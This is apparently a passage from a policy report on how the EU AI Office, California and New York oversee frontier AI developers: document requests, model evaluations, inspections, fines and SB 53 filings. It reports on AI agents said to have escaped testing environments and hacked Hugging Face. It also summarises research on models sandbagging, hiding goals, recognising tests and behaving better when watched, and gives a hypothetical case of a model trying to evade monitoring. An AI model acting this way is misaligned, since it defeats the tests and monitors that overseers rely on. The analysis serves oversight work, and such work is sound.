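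The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers disclosed very little or nothing about their data. The public summary is the only Article 53 document that outsiders can check, and if so many companies didn't publish it, the files that only officials can request may be no better.

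dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) repeats a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. If the report is right, it is the best evidence so far of what the legal power adds, because the Office still needed to compel more information from two companies that had signed the Code and were cooperating.

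By late November the Commission had asked for further details. According to a Rapporteur report cited in Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question concerns an industry trend as much as any one company's conduct, so the Commission is evidently not reading "necessary" narrowly.

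The most recent account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026), cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or delay until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. This is not yet an investigation in the legal sense, although some press reports call it one, and the Commission has announced no fine under Article 101.

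The main dispute will probably be over the research exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think it does not cover testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models involved, or close relatives, were already on the EU market. If a close relative was, the company owed a risk assessment for it, and an escape during testing is surely relevant to whether that assessment was adequate. The Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

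### What can follow an answer

If the documents convince the Commission that something is wrong, it can request under Article 93 of the AI Act that the provider take measures to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by Cornelißen, mentioned recall as an option for "extreme cases".

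The Commission can request new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 of the Act has raised serious and substantiated concern. Documents alone don't meet this condition, however alarming they are, so the AI Office would have to evaluate the model first. The provider can shorten the process by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

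The Commission can act more quickly if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The implementing rules then allow it to order interim measures on a prima facie finding of infringement, even before it opens proceedings. Such an order can keep a model off the market, and documents could be enough to justify it.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on product safety checks. The Commission must state its exact grounds and tell the provider how to appeal. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to comment before acting, unless the matter is too urgent.

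The Commission can request documents without opening proceedings, but it opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. It sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. The company can also see the Commission's file at this stage. The Commission then decides whether to impose a fine, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

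The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million if that is higher, depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies instead, so a young company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it. The calculation uses the preceding year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the same provider had a turnover of €8 billion a year earlier, and the Commission fined it early enough for that year to count, the maximum would be €240 million.

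These amounts are maximums, and the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine. It must also take commitments under the Code into account, so signatories may receive lower fines. A false answer to a document request is a ground for a fine even if the model is safe. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them. A developer that is determined to keep a document secret can accept a single fine with a known maximum more easily than a daily one.

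The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. If a company gave a misleading answer on 1 September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031 to fine it. Another request in September 2029 would extend the deadline to September 2034, and further requests could extend it to September 2036 at most, plus any time spent in court. This helps the AI Office because whistleblowers often come forward years later.

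### Trade secrets and the burden on companies

Developers object that these documents contain some of their most valuable information. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. A Model Report describes a model's abilities and safeguards, so an unredacted copy would help a competitor or someone trying to get past those safeguards.

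The Act requires officials to keep information confidential, and the implementing rules add detailed protection once proceedings are open. A company can mark business secrets, but the Commission may require it to justify its claims document by document and to supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must tell the company and wait a week for objections before disclosing anything.

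The risk is greatest when the Commission uses one company's documents in a case against another. The accused company's staff see only redacted versions, but a small number of its outside lawyers and experts may read the full text. These lawyers and experts must tell the Commission if they take a job with the accused company or one of its competitors within three years. The Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would do more harm than good.

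Companies may hesitate to give the Commission documents voluntarily, because by doing so they agree in advance that others may get access to them under these rules. A cautious lawyer might advise waiting for a formal request, although the same safeguards apply either way.

The other complaint is about the amount of work. A developer that releases a new model every few months has to write a Model Report for each, although the Code requires less for a model that is similar to an earlier one and at least as safe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, saying the rules were unclear and overlapped. The legislature did not grant the pause for general-purpose models.

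The largest developers have a weak case that the burden is serious, because they need most of this information to run their own tests, and the Annex XI file largely records decisions their engineers have already made. A company with a few dozen employees and a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case. It can ask for longer deadlines but not for a lower maximum fine. The AI Office also has a burden, since 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety and they have to read whatever the companies send (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

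## Testing models and inspecting companies in the European Union

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to test models. The official who doubted the pathogen test, for example, might have the complete results and still be unable to tell whether the model couldn't coach a novice or the testers gave up too early. More documents wouldn't settle that, so someone would have to try the model.

### From the decision to the test

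The Office can test whether a provider complies with the Act only after it has asked for documents under Article 91 and can explain which questions the documents left unanswered.

The other ground for testing is an investigation of systemic risks. In the European Commission's text of Article 92, this ground doesn't require an earlier request for documents, so it is the faster route in an emergency. The article mentions a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel as a typical reason to use it, but the Office can act without one.

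Under Article 90, the panel can alert the Commission when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert has to describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission doesn't have to act on it, though inaction would be hard to defend if the risk later materialised.

On either ground, the Office must consult the AI Board but doesn't need its agreement. Waiting for a Board meeting could be a problem. Uuk reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Some developers release a new model in less time than that. Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to happen at a meeting, so a written one is presumably enough.

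The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access and stating the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means of access, and it can set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Speed standards matter because a company that allowed only 100 queries an hour would stretch a test of 50,000 queries to three weeks. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

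The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the questions, train the model to refuse those specific questions, and do better on the next test without making the model any safer.

The Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run them. The Commission finds experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or picks them directly from the Scientific Panel. To judge their independence, it looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with the provider or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. Under the regulation, the Commission only has to take such contracts into account. A strict ban would exclude some of the best candidates,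 because many of the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models gained it by working for the developers. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

### What each level of access can establish

The Commission has to choose a level of access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator with too little access can answer only some of the questions an official might have.

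An evaluator can find out whether the safeguards hold against a determined user by querying the released product. An official can do this with an ordinary account and doesn't need Article 92. If an evaluator sends *n* independent requests and the safeguards never fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 refusals, for example, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. That is not very reassuring for a product that receives millions of requests a day, and the bound holds only for requests like the ones the evaluator tried.

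Refusals also don't show what the model could do. If it refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, a tester can't tell from the refusal alone whether it could have given a correct explanation.

To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a version with the safeguards removed. The developer can switch off the filters that screen questions and answers, and provide a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse. This is the right level of access for the official in the example, because the company's claim was about what the model can do. If the unprotected version gives working instructions, public safety depends entirely on the safeguards and on nobody stealing the weights. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence, because someone with better prompts or tools might still get them.

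Reasoning traces are the text that many models write before they answer. Developers often show users only a summary, so seeing the full trace usually requires special access. A trace can reveal that a model deliberately gave a poor answer, but a harmless trace doesn't prove much. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their traces. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

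Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can look for patterns in them that are associated with deception, for example, and then change the numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The regulation lets the Commission ask for access to "inspect and modify the system state", which seems to cover both reading and changing activations.

An evaluator who has the weights can also train the model further, which may be the best way to expose a model that hides its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Queries alone failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes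 improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

Training records also help explain why a model behaves as it does. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only send queries did not. One experiment with four teams is limited evidence, but it fits the other results. The regulation's list of examples does not include training data, so the Commission would have to treat it as part of employee-level access or request it under Article 91.

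The Commission might not need a large computing centre to use the weights. At two bytes per parameter, the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 800 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte chips, and running the model would take some additional memory. Security is the greater difficulty, because someone could also steal the copy on the Commission's computers. Evaluators will therefore probably do most of this work on the provider's own machines.

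### Models that recognise tests

The calculation with 3,000 refusals assumed that a model behaves the same way in a test as with real users, which researchers now have good reason to doubt.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly rate the test item as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the study shows that models can tell the difference but doesn't show whether they behave differently as a result.

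Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) addressed the second point in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which studied covert actions, such as withholding information that a model should have disclosed. Models took fewer of these actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. The researchers showed that this link is causal by altering the reasoning themselves. In a related experiment, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), researchers suppressed the internal activations associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more in some cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, lists models' ability to recognise tests among the reasons why testing before release has become harder.

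A rough calculation shows how much this can weaken a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the 95% limit on the failure rate in real use becomes:

3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean results count as only 300, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The evaluator can't measure *r* reliably from the answers, because a model that recognises a test may not say so. A bad result, such as the model giving away the recipe for a pathogen, counts in full whether or not the model recognised the test.

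This is the strongest argument for asking for deep access from the start. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can at least look for signs that the model recognizes a test and suppress them. More realistic tests also help, as do unpublished tests, which can't have been in the model's training data.

### Entering premises and questioning staff

The Commission can fine a company that refuses access, but the Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't allow officials to inspect the company's premises. Articles 88 to 94 cover monitoring, alerts, document requests, evaluations, corrective measures and the provider's rights. They don't mention entering buildings, sealing rooms or questioning employees.

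The implementing regulation mentions "internal access" and access to the hosting infrastructure, so evaluators could well end up working in the company's office. But the company would be letting them in to use the model, and they couldn't search its files, because an implementing regulation can't create a power of search that the Act itself lacks. The structured dialogue doesn't let the Commission choose which employees to question either, since the company decides whom to send. The closest substitute for an interview is a list of written questions under Article 91, which the company's lawyers will help to answer.

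EU officials have far stronger powers over large online platforms. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, lets the Commission inspect the premises of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Inspectors can copy records, demand explanations of algorithms and IT systems, and question staff on the spot.

National authorities have similar powers under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which covers the safety of products such as toys and machinery. They can enter business premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity, and take those samples apart. The AI Office also has these powers, but only for AI systems, not for models. The AI Act has separate rules for models, such as GPT-6, and for the systems people use, such as ChatGPT.

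| | Models (AI Act, Article 92) | A developer's own AI products (AI Act, Article 75a) | Very large platforms (DSA, Article 69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter premises | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| Question staff on the spot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seal rooms and records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the technology | Yes, up to employee-level access | Yes, with explanations | Yes, with explanations |
| Daily penalty for resisting | No rate in the Act | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

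### Article 75 and the Digital Omnibus

The original 2024 Act already gave the AI Office a role in supervising products, with all the powers of a market surveillance authority over any AI system whose provider had also developed the underlying model (Springlex, *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, 2024). ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat are examples. The Act said little about how the Office should use those powers.

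The Digital Omnibus changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Office now has exclusive supervision of these systems. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. The rule also applies when the system and the model come from different companies in the same group, so a developer can't avoid it by having a subsidiary run the chatbot.

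The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities still supervise some uses of a developer's own models, including systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems in products that have their own EU safety rules.

The new Article 75a, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets officials enter any business premises of the company in the Union, examine and copy data on any medium, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms for as long as the inspection requires. They can also inspect remotely. They don't have to open a formal investigation first, which would require reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that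 the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive but can't demand the Office's case file.

The Office can also order a company to keep documents and data. Article 92 contains no such order, which is a serious omission when the evidence consists of logs that a company might routinely delete after a few weeks. And the Office can make a company pay for every day it resists. The wording of the cap is clumsy, but it most plausibly means 5% of average daily turnover. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, that is:

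0.05 × €20 billion / 365 ≈ €2.7 million a day

Article 75a gives the Office all the powers in the product regulation, including undercover purchases, so an official could presumably open an account under another name and test a chatbot as an ordinary customer. The company then couldn't give the tester special treatment, though the model might still detect the test.

The Office can use an inspection of the product to learn about the model only to a limited extent, because the inspection has to concern the rules for AI systems. At the end of 2026, these are mainly the bans on certain practices and the duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content. The postponed rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The duty to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen belongs to the rules for models, so the Office can't use it to justify such an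 inspection.

Inspectors may find evidence unrelated to the purpose of their inspection. Suppose they visit a developer's Dublin office to check how its chatbot labels images, and find an email in which an engineer calls the pathogen test worthless. Article 75a limits the use of what they collect to the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the duties on models. EU competition law suggests how a court might treat the email. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't use documents from an inspection for a different purpose, but can open a new inquiry to verify what it happened to see. The AI Office could therefore request the email and everything connected with it under Article 91.

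However, it couldn't plan such a discovery. In 2015 the Court annulled two inspections of Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate suspicion before an earlier search. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the Office also may not use a general power to get round the limits that the law specifies for a related power.

Evidence gathered under the DSA is even harder to reuse. Inspectors investigating X under that law might find records about Grok. But another recital says officials may use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which it is unlikely to do if the information reveals wrongdoing.

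Geography also limits inspections. Mistral has its headquarters in Paris, so inspectors could reach most of the company. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States, and an inspector in Dublin might find mainly sales staff and lawyers. Inspectors may still be able to obtain files on American servers if staff in Dublin can open them. In 2024 the President of the General Court refused to suspend a Commission inspection of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, which had objected to handing over emails stored in China. That was an interim order under a different law, but it gives American developers little reason to assume that storing files outside the EU will keep them from inspectors.

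Rather oddly, the EU may search an office to find out whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine, but not whether the model behind it can help with a cyberattack. The legislature could have changed this in the Omnibus but left Article 92 as it was. Model access probably already reveals more about a dangerous capability than a search would, which is one defence of that choice. The defence is less convincing for evidence of what the company knew and when, which often decides a case about an inadequate risk assessment.

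### How the AI Office has prepared

The Office began buying help more than a year before it could compel developers to do anything. In May 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth 9 million euros, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six contracts. Four deal with the risks that every Model Report must cover, from weapons to manipulation, and a fifth with wider effects on society. The sixth is for software and cloud infrastructure to test models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools instead of only answering questions.

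For each risk, the contractors work out with the Office how harm could occur and at what point a model becomes too dangerous. They adapt published tests and write new ones that stay private to the Commission. On request, they also do more demanding work, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. An uplift study would be the most direct way to check the claim about coaching a novice.

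FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. FAR.AI will also test models as a subcontractor on manipulation. If the Commission split the 9 million euros equally and every contract lasted three years, each contract would receive half a million euros a year. That would pay for a small team and perhaps one or two uplift studies, but not for thorough tests of every new frontier model.

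The Scientific Panel is the other main source of expertise. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, at least 80% must be nationals of the EU or of associated countries such as Norway, with no more than three from any one country. Ten of the 60 people on the European Commission's list come from other countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

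Some people on the list know the problems of testing first-hand. Marius Hobbhahn co-authored the study in which models distinguished tests from real use, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, one of the Office's contractors, and now sits on the panel that advises the Office on how to evaluate models. The independence rules are mainly about ties to developers and don't forbid this, but the Office should probably not ask Gleave to judge FAR.AI's work. The members' declarations of interest are public.

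So far the Office has asked questions rather than tested models. The scientific panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November 2026. The account mentions no evaluation under Article 92 and no qualified alert, and the Commission does not appear to have announced either by early December. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations.

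In an open letter in Uuk's newsletter, civil society groups ask the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations, and if necessary to fines and removal from the market. One reason to wait is that the Office must find the companies' documents insufficient before it can test for compliance, and it was still assessing their replies in December. An ordinary test of the released models might also reveal little about how agents broke out of an internal testing environment. Evaluators would need something close to that environment, with the same tools and permissions. But the Office could ask for this now as part of an investigation of systemic risks, and the longer it waits, the more likely the companies are to have replaced the models involved.

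The Office is also considering "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. It plans an online workshop on them in January 2027. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether this access should include models that the company uses only internally, deployment logs and advance notice of new training methods, and who should settle disputes about scope. Embedded evaluators could talk to the engineers who ran the pathogen test, which the Office can't demand under Article 92. For now, the developer would have to agree to this access.

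## Reading the filings required by California and New York

The frontier AI laws of California and New York don't give officials the power to test models, so what officials learn depends on what developers write. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to produce three documents, in addition to the incident reports covered in a later section.

| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
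|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Always online; the company reviews it at least once a year | Anyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report | By the time the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone, with redactions |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Cal OES staff who need to know |

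### The documents anyone can read

The framework is a company's plan for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company uses outside assessors to check its risks and safeguards. The law sets no minimum standard for any topic, so a company that never uses outside assessors could presumably say so and comply.

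SB 53 also requires the company to follow its framework, so a company that promises to test every model for biological risks before release, and then skips the test, breaks the law. This gives companies a reason to make few or vague promises. They can also weaken a promise later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. An official may learn more from comparing the two versions than from reading either one alone.

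Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. At a minimum, the report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Most product announcements already include this information.

Large developers must also summarize in their public reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far any outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the long technical document that many developers already publish with a new model. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as deploying it, so a company can have a model tested for months before it has to publish a report.

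The rules on redaction apply only to these published documents. A developer can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. No official approves a redaction in advance. The developer must describe what it removed and why, but only as far as the reason for the redaction permits, so a reader may learn very little about a missing passage.

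### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The documents only have to deal with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or losses above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

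- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

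Under the condition about human oversight, the risk of a model shutting down a power grid on its own can count. The risk probably doesn't count if a criminal directs the model through the same attack step by step, because the law covers help to humans only for the four kinds of weapon. The single-incident condition excludes harm that adds up slowly. Two hundred AI-run frauds that cost $10 million each would cause $2 billion in losses, but none would come close to the threshold. Harmful manipulation of people, which signatories of the EU's Code must assess for every systemic-risk model, isn't on California's list.

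The law also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material". One company might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster as material while another ignores it, and an official who reads their summaries might not notice the difference.

### The confidential summaries

Of the documents the law requires, only the summaries on internal use are likely to give Cal OES information about unreleased models before anything goes wrong. The law describes their contents only as "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It doesn't specify a length, topics to cover or a method of assessment, or require a named person to sign. Cal OES quotes this wording on the web page that links to its portal and adds no instructions about what to include.

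California requires a summary of "any" assessment of the risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter seems to have nothing to summarise. It can't simply stop assessing, because its framework must describe how it assesses that risk, and it must follow the framework. But if the company commits in its framework to one assessment a year, it could reasonably send one summary a year. The company chooses the schedule and informs Cal OES in writing. The schedule must be reasonable, and a court could find that it isn't, but Cal OES has no stated right to reject it.

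It is also unclear what happens to a summary after Cal OES receives it. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It lets Cal OES pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention the summaries there. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know", which might exclude the Attorney General's staff, the only people who can sue over a bad summary. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers can't use it to obtain them.

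### Two summaries that might both comply

Suppose a developer has spent a quarter using an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. A detailed summary might read:

> From January to March we used one unreleased model to write code and run experiments. In 400 simulated tasks that gave it a reason to avoid monitoring, it tried to do so six times. Our monitoring software caught five of those attempts. The model may have recognised some of the tasks as tests, so the true rate could be higher. Outside evaluators reviewed our methods but did not have the model's weights. We judge the risk of a catastrophic incident to be low as long as a person approves every connection to outside networks. We would reassess if the model found a way to switch off the monitoring.

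The same company could instead send this:

> We assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from our internal use of frontier models between January and March, following our published framework. We concluded that the risk is low and that our safeguards are adequate.

An official can do something with the detailed version. The monitoring software missed one attempt in 400 tasks. The earlier rule of 3/*n* applies when a test finds no failures; with one failure, the 3 becomes about 4.7:

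4.7 / 400 ≈ 1.2%

If the model behaves the same way outside tests, the official can therefore be 95% confident that it escapes notice in fewer than about 12 of every 1,000 such tasks. If it recognised half the tests and behaved well in those, the limit doubles to about 24. The official can also see that the company's conclusion depends on one safeguard, a person approving connections, and can ask how carefully that person checks.

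From the short version, the official couldn't answer any of these questions:

- Which models did the company assess, and has it released any of them?
- What does it use them for, and can they reach the internet or the code that trains the next model?
- What tests did it run, and what were the results?
- Did a model try to get round its monitoring, and did anyone notice at the time?
- How sure are the assessors, and what would change their minds?
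- Did anyone outside the company check the work, or anyone inside it disagree?
- Has the risk gone up since the last summary?

The company has a decent legal argument that its summary of an internal-use assessment can leave out the results. SB 53 requires transparency reports to include summaries of the assessments and, as a separate item, of their results, but for internal use it requires only a summary of the assessment. A lawyer could argue that the legislature omitted results from the internal-use requirement deliberately.

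The Attorney General could answer that the law requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and that one of its findings calls for reporting that gives the government "timely and accurate information". A conclusion alone is also arguably not a summary of an assessment, because it leaves out how the company reached it. A court might well accept a page of general reasoning without figures, but two sentences would be riskier for the company.

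### Whether Cal OES can ask for more

Cal OES can ask the company questions, but the company can decline to answer, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand answers or documents. Cal OES can't fix the problem by regulation either, because the law authorises it to make regulations only to accept a federal standard in place of California's incident reporting.

An official who receives the short summary and wants to see the full assessment therefore has to rely on the company's goodwill or on the Attorney General, who has general powers to investigate businesses (see the next section). Even then, the company might not have kept the assessment, because the five-year retention rule for redacted public documents doesn't cover the assessments behind the confidential summaries.

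SB 53 gives officials limited means to verify what companies claim. They can compare a company's documents with each other and with what the released model does, and they can receive warnings from employees, but the law doesn't entitle them to any test results beyond what the company chooses to summarise. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is therefore more accurate in describing SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence than in describing it as empowering public bodies to verify their claims.

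### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Unlike the EU's rule against false answers, this ban isn't limited to what a company tells a regulator. It appears to cover blog posts and perhaps a chief executive's interviews.

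The exception covers only statements that are both reasonable and made in good faith, so sincere optimism doesn't protect a company that had no good grounds for it. Suppose the company in the example sent the short summary after its monitoring software had missed one attempt in six. "Our safeguards are adequate" might still be a reasonable opinion, but it would be much harder to defend if the company's own assessors had written that the safeguards were inadequate. The Attorney General would need the assessors' document to prove that they had.

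Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so the law forbids them to make false statements but sets no fine. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law on unfair competition against them instead.

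The provider in the earlier example, with a turnover of €20 billion, risked an EU fine of up to €600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. If the same company sent none of its four summaries in a year, and a court counted each as a violation, it would risk $4 million in California, or $1 million per violation. If a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, $1 million is about 26 minutes of the company's revenue, and the Attorney General would have to prove 600 violations to reach the EU maximum.

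The cap matters less where a company cares about its reputation, because a lawsuit accusing a developer of lying about catastrophic risk would get plenty of attention. But a lawsuit over a confidential summary that only lacks detail would get little, and the Attorney General might spend more on the case than a court could award.

### The first year

The public frameworks were the first filings. Anthropic published its framework for the California law in December 2025, before the law took effect, and other large developers adapted their existing safety policies. OpenAI's framework drew an early complaint in February 2026, when The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the framework required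 those safeguards only when a model also had another ability, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had. The dispute was over how to interpret a sentence OpenAI had written, and The Midas Project couldn't take it to court because only the Attorney General can.

Nobody outside the state government knows how many confidential summaries Cal OES has received. If the law covers five to eight companies, as Brookings estimated, and each files every quarter, Cal OES would receive 20 to 32 a year, few enough for one analyst to read carefully. From January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed, but it doesn't have to report on the summaries. The public may therefore never learn whether the summaries are more like the detailed example or the short one.

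There has been little guidance beyond the Cal OES web page. The main other activity was a consultation by the California Department of Technology, which took comments until June 2026 on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. It didn't ask what a useful summary should contain.

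The July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how high the law's thresholds are. California officials decided that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

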